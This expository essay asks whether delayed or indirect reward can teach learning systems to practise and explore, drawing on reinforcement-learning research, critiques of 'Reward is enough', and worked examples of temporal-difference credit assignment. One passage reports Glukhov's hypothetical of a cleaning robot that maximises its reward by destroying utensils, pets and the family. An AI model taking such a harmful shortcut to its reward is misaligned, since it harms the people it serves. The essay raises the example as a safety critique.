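# Can delayed reward teach a learning system to do things that bring no immediate benefit?

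## The question and its terms

Children and young animals spend much of their time on activities that bring them nothing they need at the time. A child who stacks blocks for an hour gets no food, warmth or safety from it, and any improvement in her dexterity and sense of balance may not matter for years. Can a delayed or indirect reward by itself teach a learning system to pursue such activities and so build general ability, even when nothing in the system refers to the later success? Biologists and psychologists have studied this question through play, and computer scientists through reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

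A 2010 simulation reproduces the child's case in a setting where every quantity can be observed. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. The agent can move, open a box, and eat. An opened box stays half open for one step, and the agent can eat what is inside only during that step. Then the prey escapes, and the box closes at a random time, about ten steps later on average. In one version of the experiment, each agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000. With the best reward settings the researchers found, the agent still runs back and forth opening the empty boxes, and it has learned the route between them by the time food appears.

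### Reward, return, value

*Reward* here means a number whose total the learning system is trained to maximize. The word doesn't imply pleasure. Under those best settings, the agent receives −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step, −0.01 for a hungry step in which a box stands half open, and 0.3 or 0.5 for the step after a meal. So opening an empty box is rewarding only in comparison with an ordinary hungry step, since both rewards are negative.

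A *policy* is a rule that maps the agent's situation to its next action, or to a probability for each action. Part of a policy might be "when hungry and beside a closed box, open it." The *return* is the total reward from some point onwards, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each further step of delay.

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Singh and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, at 0.99. A meal 100 steps away then counts for about 37% as much as a meal now, and a meal 10,000 steps away counts for almost nothing (the factor is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴). The discounted prospect of food therefore cannot explain why the agent opens empty boxes at the start of its life. The researchers do not apply the discount when they score a lifetime. That score, which they call fitness, is the number of meals the agent eats.

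Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define the *value function* of a policy as the return to expect from a given situation if the agent follows that policy. A learning system has to estimate it. The boxes agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of a situation s and an action a, and after every step it corrects the entry it has just used:

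Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, b ranges over the actions available there, and α is a small step size. Each update moves the entry a little towards the reward received plus the best that can be expected from the new situation. Once eating brings reward, the half-open box gains value, then the closed box, then the squares on the way to it. This is one solution to the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which earlier actions helped bring about a later reward.

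*Exploration* means giving up some present reward to gain information or reach new situations. The boxes agent explores crudely, by taking a random action with a fixed probability at each step. An agent that never leaves the first box it finds will not find the other, while one that wanders all the time will miss meals. Amin and colleagues consider this trade-off one of the field's crucial open problems.

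*Extrinsic* reward is reward for the outcome the designer wants, or that natural selection acts on. In the grid, that means meals. *Intrinsic* reward arises inside the system for things such as novelty, surprise or learning, whatever the outcome. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004), an earlier paper with the same main title, describes a simulated playroom similar to the example of the child and her blocks, in which pressing a blue block turns on music. The agent receives intrinsic reward for a change in light or sound in proportion to how badly it predicted the change. The first bursts of music therefore bring a lot of reward, and later ones bring less and less as the agent learns to predict them.

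Singh and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two kinds of reward is one of degree. All of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, arise inside the animal, so where a signal arises can't distinguish the two kinds. Sex is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it. The small extra reward for a half-open box falls somewhere on this scale, since the agent receives it whether or not the box contains food.

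### Late reward and indirect reward

*Delayed reward* arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from a signal of zero until the final step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The reward comes late, but the moves contribute directly to what is rewarded, which is winning the game. A reward is *indirect* when an activity helps to obtain it, for example by winning or eating, only by building a skill or knowledge for later use.

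A reward can be indirect without being late. For example, someone who tries out an unfamiliar lock while the door is still open may need to use it a minute later, so the practice pays off indirectly but soon. The reward for stacking blocks is both indirect and late, as is the reward for opening boxes during the half of the agent's life when they are empty.

Delay makes learning harder by increasing the number of steps over which value has to travel, and discounting reduces that value along the way. Although Silver and colleagues are confident in reward, they write of long or infinite streams of experience that ["without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible"]. A game of Go is short enough for a system to learn from the final score, but a childhood may be too long for a final outcome to be enough.

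Even with almost no delay, the indirect benefit of practice would make it hard to learn. Opening empty boxes changes the agent but not the grid, so when food appears, the boxes are where they would have been anyway. The agent's table takes account of its position, its hunger, the state of the boxes and any food on its square, but not how well it already knows the route. The table therefore has no way to credit opening the boxes for improving the agent's skill. A learner whose inputs included some record of its own competence would not face this particular problem, nor would a training process that compared whole lifetimes.

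### Not representing the success

A system *represents the distant success* if it has an explicit goal, a model or a prediction that refers to the later payoff. A pianist who practises scales for an audition represents it in the fullest sense. A system can fall short of full representation in at least three ways, and people arguing about delayed reward often shift from one to another.

A system can learn to predict value without having an explicit goal. After hundreds of meals, the boxes agent heads for a closed box because the numbers in its table rise in that direction. The table distinguishes squares with food from squares without, but nothing in it marks food as the goal. On a strict reading, each number is a prediction and therefore a minimal representation, but it represents only how much reward to expect, not what the reward will be for. The learner can form such a prediction only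 if, in its own experience, the activity has been followed by the payoff or by something that already predicts it.

A system may also have neither a goal nor a prediction, but have drives that an outer process such as evolution selected. The boxes agent is in this position during the first half of its life, when it is hungry and has never eaten, so no entry in its table can result from a meal. Meals still influenced the agent's design, because Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward settings in simulated lifetimes to find the one under which agents ate most.

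The later success may also never have occurred, to this learner or to any predecessor. The child may one day use her feel for what makes a tower stand in a trade that does not exist yet, so neither learning nor selection can have drawn on that success. If she stacks blocks anyway, something else must be the cause, perhaps a general drive or more ordinary successes that the same activity used to bring. The cause can even be a side effect of how a learner calculates its estimates. Singh and colleagues point out that a small uniform penalty for being hungry makes the agent's initial estimates, which start near zero, too optimistic. Each action it tries turns out worse than estimated, so untried actions look better by comparison, and the agent explores efficiently without being rewarded for exploring.

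There is no reason to expect the same answer in all of these cases. Proof that a value estimate can pass credit for a reward back over a thousand steps would not settle whether selection can produce a liking for play, let alone whether anything prepares a learner for an unprecedented success.

### Fun now, useful to ancestors

Biologists distinguish two kinds of answer to why a kitten pounces on a leaf. The *proximate* answer is that pouncing is fun, which is what motivates the kitten at that moment. The *ultimate* answer explains why the tendency evolved, which may have been that kittens that pounced grew into cats that left more offspring. The usual definitions of play rely on this distinction. According to Pellis and Pellis, these definitions commonly describe play as voluntary, done for its own sake and without immediate function, which allows for a function much later.

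Neither answer is certain. Held and Špinka (2011) report that researchers think of play as pleasurable but do not yet fully understand its mechanisms or functions. Sometimes there may be no ultimate answer. According to Pellis, Burghardt and colleagues in *Modeling play*, play is relatively rare in the animal kingdom and arose several times, and some forms of it, especially the earliest, may have had no function.

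The distinction lines up with two processes of learning, one nested in the other. The *inner process* is learning within one lifetime, from whatever rewards the learner happens to have. The *outer process* is the slower selection or training across lifetimes that shapes the learner, its rewards included. "It is fun" belongs to the inner process and "it helped ancestors" to the outer. Singh and colleagues write the outer process as a search for the reward function r* that yields the highest average fitness:

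r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all candidate reward functions r

Here h is the full history of one lifetime spent learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average is over the environments an agent may be born into. The boxes can stand in six arrangements, which vary from one life to the next, so each agent has to learn its own. But food comes in boxes that need opening in every life, so a reward function can build in that knowledge.

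In an artificial system, the designer can take the place of natural selection. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the choice of an agent's internal rewards as a separate optimisation problem and measure success by the designer's goals.

To explain why an outer process would give an agent a taste for opening boxes, or for play, instead of only a desire for the final outcome, Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who wrote on evolution and utility in 2006. An agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do best by aiming directly at having descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating.

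Curiosity could in principle come from the inner process instead. A baby looks around, food or comfort follows, and looking around becomes attractive by association. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement, and the drive theory that Clark Hull developed in the 1940s depended on it. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists rejected it as an explanation of curiosity. First, children explore very soon after birth, before many such pairings could have occurred. Second, a learned reward loses its force unless the original reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore does not. This is good evidence about how animals come by their curiosity, but it leaves open whether another learner with a different history could acquire the same habits from delayed reward alone.

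The word "reward" is also ambiguous, because it can apply to both processes or only to one. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as one possible reward signal. In that sense, an inherited taste for play is something a very late reward has taught over many generations. If "reward" covers only the signal within one lifetime, the same taste is built in, and its existence is evidence for building things in.

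### Three positions

One position is that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment will produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. On this view, practice and exploration need no separate incentive, because a learner that keeps getting better at collecting reward will come to do whatever helps it collect more.

Another view treats play as a distinct stage of development, in which the young build skills before they face the tasks that require them. Chentanez and colleagues describe children at play as repeating what produces an interesting result until they are good at it and bored with it, without needing a later reward to guide them.

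The remaining position is that evolution or a designer must build in intrinsic motivation, meaning a reward for novelty, surprise or learning. On this view, rewards for outcomes are often too sparse to guide a learner, or are placed where they lead it into a dead end.

The camps share some members and some claims. Satinder Singh co-wrote *Reward is enough* and both papers on intrinsically motivated learning. *Reward is enough* also allows, in a footnote, that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves.

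## The argument that reward is enough, and the objections

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues make the most ambitious case for reward alone, using the example of a hungry squirrel. To stay fed, a squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to hide them and remember the places later. They add that it needs some social skill, because a squirrel that can bluff about its hiding places will lose fewer nuts to thieves. They argue that the squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for memory or motor control, because all these abilities help increase a single quantity, satiation, which is the negative of hunger.

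### From one reward to many abilities

Silver and colleagues argue that the natural world is so complicated that an animal needs a range of sophisticated abilities to succeed in it. They take total reward as the measure of success, so they conclude that any behaviour that maximises total reward there must show those abilities, whether or not anyone set out to produce them. When they say that an environment "demands" an ability, they are in effect saying that an agent without it would collect less reward.

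Silver and colleagues conclude that very different rewards may lead to much the same abilities. Suppose an agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it would have to find pebble beaches and learn how tides move the stones. It might then persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles, or found a company that collects them.

Silver and colleagues claim that language, perception and other abilities will arise as by-products of pursuing some ordinary goal. This makes their hypothesis more than the trivial point that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding every grammatical sentence. If they are right, a child needs no separate reward for manual skill, as long as that skill makes it easier to get whatever does reward her.

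Herbert Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, objects that the reasoning is circular. On his reading, *Reward is enough* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures that ability by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximisation of reward. This is a fair complaint about "intelligence" in the abstract, but it applies less to particular abilities such as memory or tool use, which a researcher can define and test without mentioning reward.

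### A perfect maximiser and an actual learner

Silver and colleagues make two claims, the first much easier to defend than the second. Their *hypothesis* is about an agent that already maximises reward well, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and they leave open how to build one. Their *conjecture* is that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment will in practice develop general intelligence.

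Whether a perfect maximiser would practise a skill for later use depends on how it adds up rewards over time. Suppose practice makes an animal miss one meal in every 100 steps for 1,000 steps, then brings it one extra meal in every 100 steps for the next 10,000. If the animal maximises its total number of meals, it should practise, because it gives up 10 and gains 100. If it maximises a total in which meals are discounted by 0.99 per step, it should not, because the discounted loss is about 23,000 times the discounted gain. Silver and colleagues accept either way of totalling reward, so even their hypothesis does not imply that an ideal agent will always do the practice that would serve it best in the long run.

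A bigger problem with the conjecture is that a learner may never find an ability that would increase its reward. Roitblat gives the example of a mouse thrown into a cave. Flying and navigating by sonar would be very useful to it there, as they are to bats, but the mouse learns neither.

Silver and colleagues try to close this gap with a conditional claim. They write that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its total reward, it must eventually produce any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition. A learner improves by comparing things it has tried, so if neither the first hour of practice nor the next fifty affect its reward, nothing in its experience favours continuing.

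The word "repeatedly" also matters, because a skill that is rewarded only once, decades later, is not in repeated demand. A child does need a steady hand every day, to eat and dress. Stacking blocks may get its appeal from these everyday uses, in which case the learning comes from the frequent small rewards and the late one contributes nothing.

### What the authors concede

A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge must therefore be innate, although they expect learned knowledge to matter more in richer environments and longer lives. They do not guarantee *sample efficiency*, the ability to learn from little experience, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails. How quickly abilities appear will depend partly on the learner's *inductive biases*, its built-in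 preferences for some solutions over others. They also insist on intermediate feedback, which is a further concession.

"Reward is enough" makes its most important concession in a passage on evolution. It suggests that the maximisation of fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, while trial-and-error learning from an *intrinsic* reward may explain how it becomes an adult's, and it cites the 2010 paper with the boxes experiment in support. The paper therefore allows that humans, the clearest case of general intelligence, may learn from a reward that evolution supplied because it served fitness. This is compatible with the view that curiosity has to be built in.

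Silver and colleagues also address the objection that reward, a single number per step and often zero, carries too little information for an agent to learn about a complex world. They answer that a good agent learns from much more than this number. Its value function turns the prospect of later reward into a signal it can use now. It can also learn to predict its observations, including those that come with no reward, and learn by watching others. Silver and colleagues admit that learning efficiently in complex environments is still a challenge, but they prefer to face it directly than to simplify the problem.

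This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what "enough" means. Reward now sets the goal, and the agent learns much of what it needs from other information. It still has to act in ways that bring it informative observations. Silver and colleagues mention hitting a nut with a rock to see if it will break, which is an experiment and close to play. They list it as a kind of perception that reward could produce, but they don't explain what would lead an animal to pick up the rock the first time.

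These concessions leave the hypothesis about perfect maximisers intact, because none of them concerns what high reward requires. But they make the conjecture much weaker as an explanation of how systems learn in practice. Few critics would deny that trial and error can do a great deal when the learner also has some innate knowledge, frequent feedback, suitable biases and perhaps an intrinsic reward.

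The practical evidence is also narrow. It comes from board games, Atari games and robotic grasping, which Silver and colleagues themselves call far narrower than the world an animal faces. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel relays Toby Ord's point that DeepMind's MuZero was a general method for producing specialists, since its makers had to train it separately for each game. Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, replies that they never set out to make one agent for all the games. That is a good defence of the method, but it means the games provide little evidence about general ability.

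### Cheaper ways to the same reward

Silver and colleagues' second main example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. They expect it to learn to handle utensils, predict messes from conversation and encourage young children to make fewer of them, and they write that behaviour which maximises cleanliness must yield such abilities. Glukhov (2022) disagrees in *Reward is not enough*, arguing that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Glukhov concludes that people have to impose constraints from outside, because a robot can't be left to discover by trial and error that it must not kill.

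The best reply is that a robot would need perception, planning and skilled movement to cause all that destruction. Glukhov's example then shows that the reward is dangerous, not that the robot would lack intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) share the concern about safety. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, they argue for rewards with several separate components, partly because they think training on a single number carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

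But accepting this reply means giving up part of the original claim. A robot that has removed the children will never learn to reason with them. Practice is usually the longer route to a reward, and when there is a shortcut, a maximiser takes it and does not acquire the abilities that practice would have taught.

The resources needed to maintain an ability raise a similar problem. Glukhov points out that better eyesight could in theory bring a web-building spider more reward, but the spider sees poorly because good eyes take a lot of resources to maintain where it lives. A defender can count the use of those resources as negative reward, so that the spider is still maximising reward. This preserves the principle, but the richness of an environment is then not enough to predict which abilities a maximiser will have. Playing with blocks for an hour also takes energy and attention, and a child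 whose parents feed her either way has no obvious food-related reason to spend them.

### Where new behaviour comes from

Roitblat's main objection is that reward only selects among alternatives, which something else has to supply. Mutation and recombination supply them in evolution, and designers supply them in artificial systems. He thinks researchers tend to overlook how much they have supplied. Behaviourists trained pigeons to peck at a lit key for grain, and it was many years before anyone discovered that pigeons in a dark box will peck at a lit key without any reward. AlphaZero began with the rules of its games, a board position as input, a probability for each move as output, and a method for searching ahead, so it never had to find out that it was playing a game or that players take turns.

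In a comment below Roitblat's article, a reader replies that neither the behaviourists nor the DeepMind group believe a brain starts out blank. The reader argues that animals inherit mechanisms for learning, and that the rewards of survival and reproduction shaped those mechanisms. This may well be right, but it moves the explanation from learning within an animal's lifetime to evolution.

A better answer to the claim that reward creates nothing is that a few given actions can combine into behaviour that nobody supplied. AlphaZero's designers gave it the legal moves of Go, and it found new opening sequences. A child who can reach, grip and let go already has all the movements that stacking blocks requires. This doesn't explain why she would combine them for an hour without any reward. Random movement might occasionally put one block on another, but it is unlikely to produce a tower.

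Sutton, who has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, now makes a similar point about variation inside a neural network. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls learning by gradients alone very slow. A gradient shows which small change to the network would help right now, so the learner moves only in directions already known to be useful. Sutton also wants the network to keep producing new random units, which training would then test. He is talking about the parts of a network rather than an agent's behaviour, but practice poses the same difficulty. Its first steps bring no gain, so a learner that takes only steps with an immediate gain will never start practising.

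Sutton is more open to innate knowledge than his reputation suggests. He says in the podcast that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that they became enemies only because people attached to existing human knowledge wanted to do without learning.

### A bird that has to practise

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) raises the objection most directly relevant to practice by asking the reader to design a bird that learns to sing well. The bird's brain already contains a circuit that judges its songs, and the reader has to decide what reward the bird should receive.

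If better singing brings more reward, a bird that sings poorly gets little out of practising and may look for food instead, although it needs the practice most. If worse singing brings more reward, the bird has an incentive to sing badly. If improvement brings reward, a bird that improves very slowly would get almost nothing and would give up too soon. An adult human could want to become a good singer, but Byrnes doubts that most birds can have such a thought, or that genes could identify it and mark it as desirable.

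His solution uses two rewards for two parts of the brain. The part that controls the muscles receives more reward for a better song, while the part that decides how to spend the day receives more reward for practising when the song is bad. Byrnes reports, citing a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg, that this solution is the one that evolved.

Byrnes also argues that reward should not train perception. A man on a camping trip might wake to see a huge spider running towards him. If his brain then adjusted every connection to make such a bad experience less likely, he might sensibly stop camping, but he might also become worse at recognising spiders. Byrnes infers that brains have to train perception on something else, such as how well they predict the next sensory input.

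He complains that *Reward is enough* does not distinguish between the inner and outer processes. He thinks its thesis is trivially true of evolution but mostly false of a single reward signal that trains an animal during its life.

Byrnes expects the reply that a system with several training signals is still doing reinforcement learning, only a more sophisticated kind. On perception, the two sides are now close. Silver and colleagues allow for learning by prediction, and Sutton tells Patel that an agent's model of the world is "not learned from reward" but from seeing what follows from its actions.

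Byrnes does not consider one reply to the songbird example. A bird whose only reward came from attracting a mate would practise hardest while it sang badly, without any second signal, if it maximised reward perfectly and cared enough about next spring. But to learn to do this, it would have to connect today's practice with a mating season it has never experienced, and keep track of how well it sings. Byrnes's design avoids this problem by rewarding practice directly. His case is a thought experiment with some neuroscience behind it, so it can't rule out that another learner might manage with one late reward. It still gives a concrete reason why evolution would build in an incentive to practise, even in an animal that learns well from reward.

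### Rewards from the world

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton restated their position in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, describes as an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. Silver and Sutton write that in mathematics, coding and science, what AI can extract from human data is rapidly approaching a limit. They want agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions over a long lifetime.

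The rewards in this scheme are *grounded*, meaning they come from the agent's environment rather than from a person's advance judgement of what the agent should do. People can still be part of that environment. A passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) gives examples of a user reporting whether a cake was tasty, how tiring some exercise was, or how much a headache hurts. Users can also set broad goals, which help determine which of the many available signals count as reward.

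Such an agent would have much more help than the pebble collector, because it would get feedback about the cake within hours. Frequent signals like this are the intermediate feedback that Silver and colleagues had said learning requires, and choosing which signals to count is a second process that shapes the reward from outside. The essay is therefore mostly a plan for giving agents plenty of reward along the way, and its success would be weak evidence on whether a single distant reward could be enough.

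Silver left DeepMind at the start of 2026 and now runs a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of his investors, Huang and Lin, describe an agent that will learn without pre-training or imitation "in a world built to teach it". Roitblat could reasonably ask how much of the teaching its builders will have done. Silver has not softened the claim, and Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* quotes him as predicting that, if the project succeeds, its law will explain all intelligence as Darwin's explained all life. In September 2026, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* put the company's value at $5 billion and reported that it wants to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. These are still ambitions, and they add no evidence about what such an agent would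 learn.

### A reward ten years away

In the 2025 interview, Patel asks Sutton how a machine could learn to do something like founding a start-up. The payoff may come once in ten years, yet founders take sensible steps towards it. Sutton says that reinforcement learning has a well-understood answer, and he explains it with chess. A player learns a value function that predicts whether she will win. When she captures a piece, the prediction goes up, and the rise rewards the move that led to the capture. Similarly, a founder who makes progress becomes more confident of succeeding, and the added confidence rewards the steps that led to it.

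This works in chess because a player can finish thousands of games and use the results to correct her predictions, but a founder may never have sold a company. Glukhov had raised the same difficulty three years earlier, in a discussion of entrepreneurship. A person has to attempt an activity many times to learn its reward by trial, and one lifetime may be too short for enough attempts at such a large project to separate skill from luck. He believes that the typical innovator's expected reward is about zero or slightly negative, and that people who take on such projects have to rely on rules of thumb, customs and habits.

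A defender of Sutton could say that the founder has already sold products, hired people and finished smaller projects, and that what she learned from them can inform her predictions about the company. A machine would need to transfer what it learned well from one situation to another to do the same. Later in the interview, Sutton says of generalising well between states, "We don't have any methods that are good at that," and he credits whatever good generalisation exists to researchers who tinkered until they found it. Patel disagrees and points to the progress of language models in mathematics and coding. Sutton answers that nobody knows what those models had already seen in training.

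The founder could also use a model of customers and competitors to work out in advance how the business might go. Sutton counts such a model as one of the four parts of an agent, along with a policy, a value function and perception. But in the 2026 podcast he says that AI has no examples yet of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrows this claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself. Both men regard this kind of planning as unfinished, though it is the ability that would help most with a ten-year project.

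The start-up is also an easier case than the child's blocks, because Sutton's founder knows what she is working towards and can tell herself that she has come closer to it. A child stacking blocks has no later success in mind, so she has no such progress to notice.

Sutton thinks an agent should be rewarded for more than the title *Reward is enough* might suggest. When Patel asks what a general agent's reward function would be, Sutton says it is arbitrary, and that for an animal it would be to avoid pain and acquire pleasure. He adds that there should be a component for the agent's increasing understanding of its environment, which he calls "sort of an intrinsic motivation".

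## What theory says about late rewards

A learner whose reward comes late faces two separate problems. It must first find the reward, then credit the early actions that led to it. Sutton's account of the start-up founder deals only with the second problem, which theory answers well. Finding the reward can be far harder, and solutions depend heavily on what the learner already knows and what it can observe when it fails.

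### Passing credit back

The usual method is *temporal-difference learning*. Instead of waiting for the final result, the learner corrects each prediction with the help of the next one. If V(s) is its estimate of the return from situation s, then after every step it makes this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the learner's earlier estimate and the estimate its latest experience supports. The boxes agent's table works the same way but has a separate entry for each action.

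One example is a chain of five situations, s₁ to s₅. One action leads from each situation to the next, and the action in s₅ earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. All estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the step size α is 0.5.

On the first run, only V(s₅) changes, because the reward and both estimates are zero at every earlier situation. V(s₅) rises by half the error, to 0.5. On the second run, s₄ leads to s₅, whose estimate is now 0.5, so V(s₄) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. With each further run, the reward affects the estimate one situation further back.

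| After run | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | V(s₃) | V(s₄) | V(s₅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| True value | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The true value of s₁ is 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Its estimate gets halfway there after nine runs and comes within 1% after about twenty.

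Suppose the learner can choose between entering the chain at s₁ and taking an immediate reward of 0.5. After eleven runs down the chain, V(s₁) is 0.48, so it takes the 0.5. After twelve runs, V(s₁) is 0.53, so it enters the chain. Like the boxes agent, it has no description of the reward at the end of the chain, only five numbers, the first of which now exceeds 0.5. This is about the strongest support there is for the claim that a delayed reward can teach a system to do something with no immediate benefit. But the learner had to go down the chain twelve times before its estimate for the chain exceeded 0.5. If it had always picked the option with the higher estimated value, it would have kept taking the 0.5 and never learned that the chain was worth more.

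Discounting reduces a reward's weight only a little over five steps but a great deal over a thousand. A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.37 when γ is 0.999. The weight halves every 69 steps with the lower γ and every 693 with the higher one. If each of the child's steps lasted a second, γ would have to be about 0.999999998 for a reward ten years away to keep half its weight.

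A designer can choose such a number, or set γ to 1 for any task with a definite end, but a higher γ makes the return noisier. If every step also brings an unrelated random reward with a variance of 1, the variance of the return is 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 for a γ of 0.99 and about 500 for 0.999. A learner that estimates the value of an early action by averaging the returns that followed it therefore needs ten times as many runs at 0.999 to detect the same benefit.

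### Faster ways to pass it

*Eligibility traces* let credit travel more than one step per run. For each situation, the learner keeps a trace along with its estimate. The trace goes up by 1 when the learner visits the situation and is then multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When a prediction error occurs, the learner corrects all its estimates at once, each in proportion to its trace. With λ at 0.9, a single run down the chain raises V(s₁) to 0.22, while the plain update leaves it at zero.

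However, a trace measures how recently something happened, not whether it helped. An irrelevant action shortly before the reward gets credit too, and only many more runs will average it out. Traces also fade. Even without discounting, a λ of 0.9 leaves a trace of about 0.00003 after 100 steps. Setting λ to 1 stops the fading, but each correction then depends on everything that happens until the end of the run, which makes the corrections noisy again.

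In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) try to work out which steps led to a late reward. They train a second network, which has a memory, to predict a run's total reward at every step. Whenever the prediction jumps, the learner immediately receives a reward equal to the size of the jump. In the Atari game Bowling, the score arrives only at the end, but the network learns that steering the ball largely determines it, so the reward moves to the steering. The researchers prove that moving rewards this way does not change which policies are best. If the predictions were perfect, the learner would have no later reward to wait for, and it could estimate an action's value by averaging the immediate rewards.

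One test of RUDDER closely resembles an activity that brings a penalty now and a reward only later. An agent on a 31-by-31 grid can defuse a bomb or run away. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty, and each step away brings a small reward. Visiting the bomb gives a reward of 1,000 with a probability of one half, but only when the run ends. RUDDER learned to visit the bomb faster than traces, plain averaging or tree search at every delay tested, and its lead over traces appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

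The gain is much smaller on ordinary tasks. When Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 of 52 Atari games and reached a higher final score on 29. They report larger gains on four games they selected for their long delays.

They also state that temporal-difference learning needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay, but that can't be true of every task. In the chain above, the first credit a situation receives does shrink exponentially with its distance from the end, by a factor of 0.45 per step. But a situation n steps from the end gets halfway to its true value after 2n − 1 runs, so doubling the delay only about doubles the number of runs needed. Exponential growth presumably requires something the chain lacks, such as competing rewards or a step size that shrinks over time.

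RUDDER's second network takes time to train and works poorly on very long sequences, so for Atari the researchers cut the games into chunks of 500 frames. Errors in the network's predictions also become false rewards. Later methods are often simpler. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads the total reward evenly over all the steps.

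A method like this could in principle reward practice, because the network processes the whole run and might learn that runs with more practice end better. But it learns only from completed runs, and for a skill whose main benefit comes twenty years later, a completed run is most of a life, so a single child can't compare many of them. The network also needs some successful runs to learn from. RUDDER stores any run with an unexpected reward so that the network can train on it repeatedly, and the RUDDER paper suggests human demonstrations as an alternative to exploration.

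### Before the first success

Many learning systems have no table of values to start from and adjust their behaviour directly. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, makes an attempt y, sees the reward r, and updates

θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π(y)

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the system, π(y) is the probability it gave to the attempt, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change that would make the attempt more likely. Methods of this kind are called *policy gradients*. The reward r multiplies everything else, so the update is zero when r is zero. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that when rewards are 0 or 1, the estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains at least one correct attempt.

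A popular variant for language models makes several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that the update is zero when all the rewards in the group are equal. Problems on which every attempt makes the same mistake therefore contribute little or nothing, although learning would help most on them. Temporal-difference learning has the same weakness, because every prediction error is zero if every reward and every estimate is zero.

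Until the first success, then, the learner depends entirely on variation in its behaviour. A lock with 20 positions illustrates how much this matters. At each position, the learner can turn left or right. A wrong turn ends the attempt with no reward, while 20 correct turns open the lock and earn a reward of 1.

A learner that turns at random needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts on average to open the lock. A second learner remembers what it has tried, repeats the turns that worked, and at the first unfamiliar position picks a turn it hasn't tried there. Each failure reveals the right turn at one more position, so this learner can fail at most 20 times. It needs at most 21 attempts to open the lock, and 11 on average.

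Memory alone does not explain the difference. Suppose each attempt runs through all 20 turns, and then the lock either opens or stays shut. A learner with a perfect memory can avoid repeating a combination, but it still needs about 524,000 attempts on average, half as many as random guessing. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that every algorithm faces this limit in some environment. With A actions and T steps per attempt, the algorithm needs about T·Aᵀ/2 steps in that environment to have an even chance of finding the best policy.

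The 21-attempt learner needs so few attempts because it can see where it failed. The reward is zero until the end in both versions of the lock, so the extra information comes from observation. This supports Silver and colleagues' reply that a good agent learns from much more than its reward.

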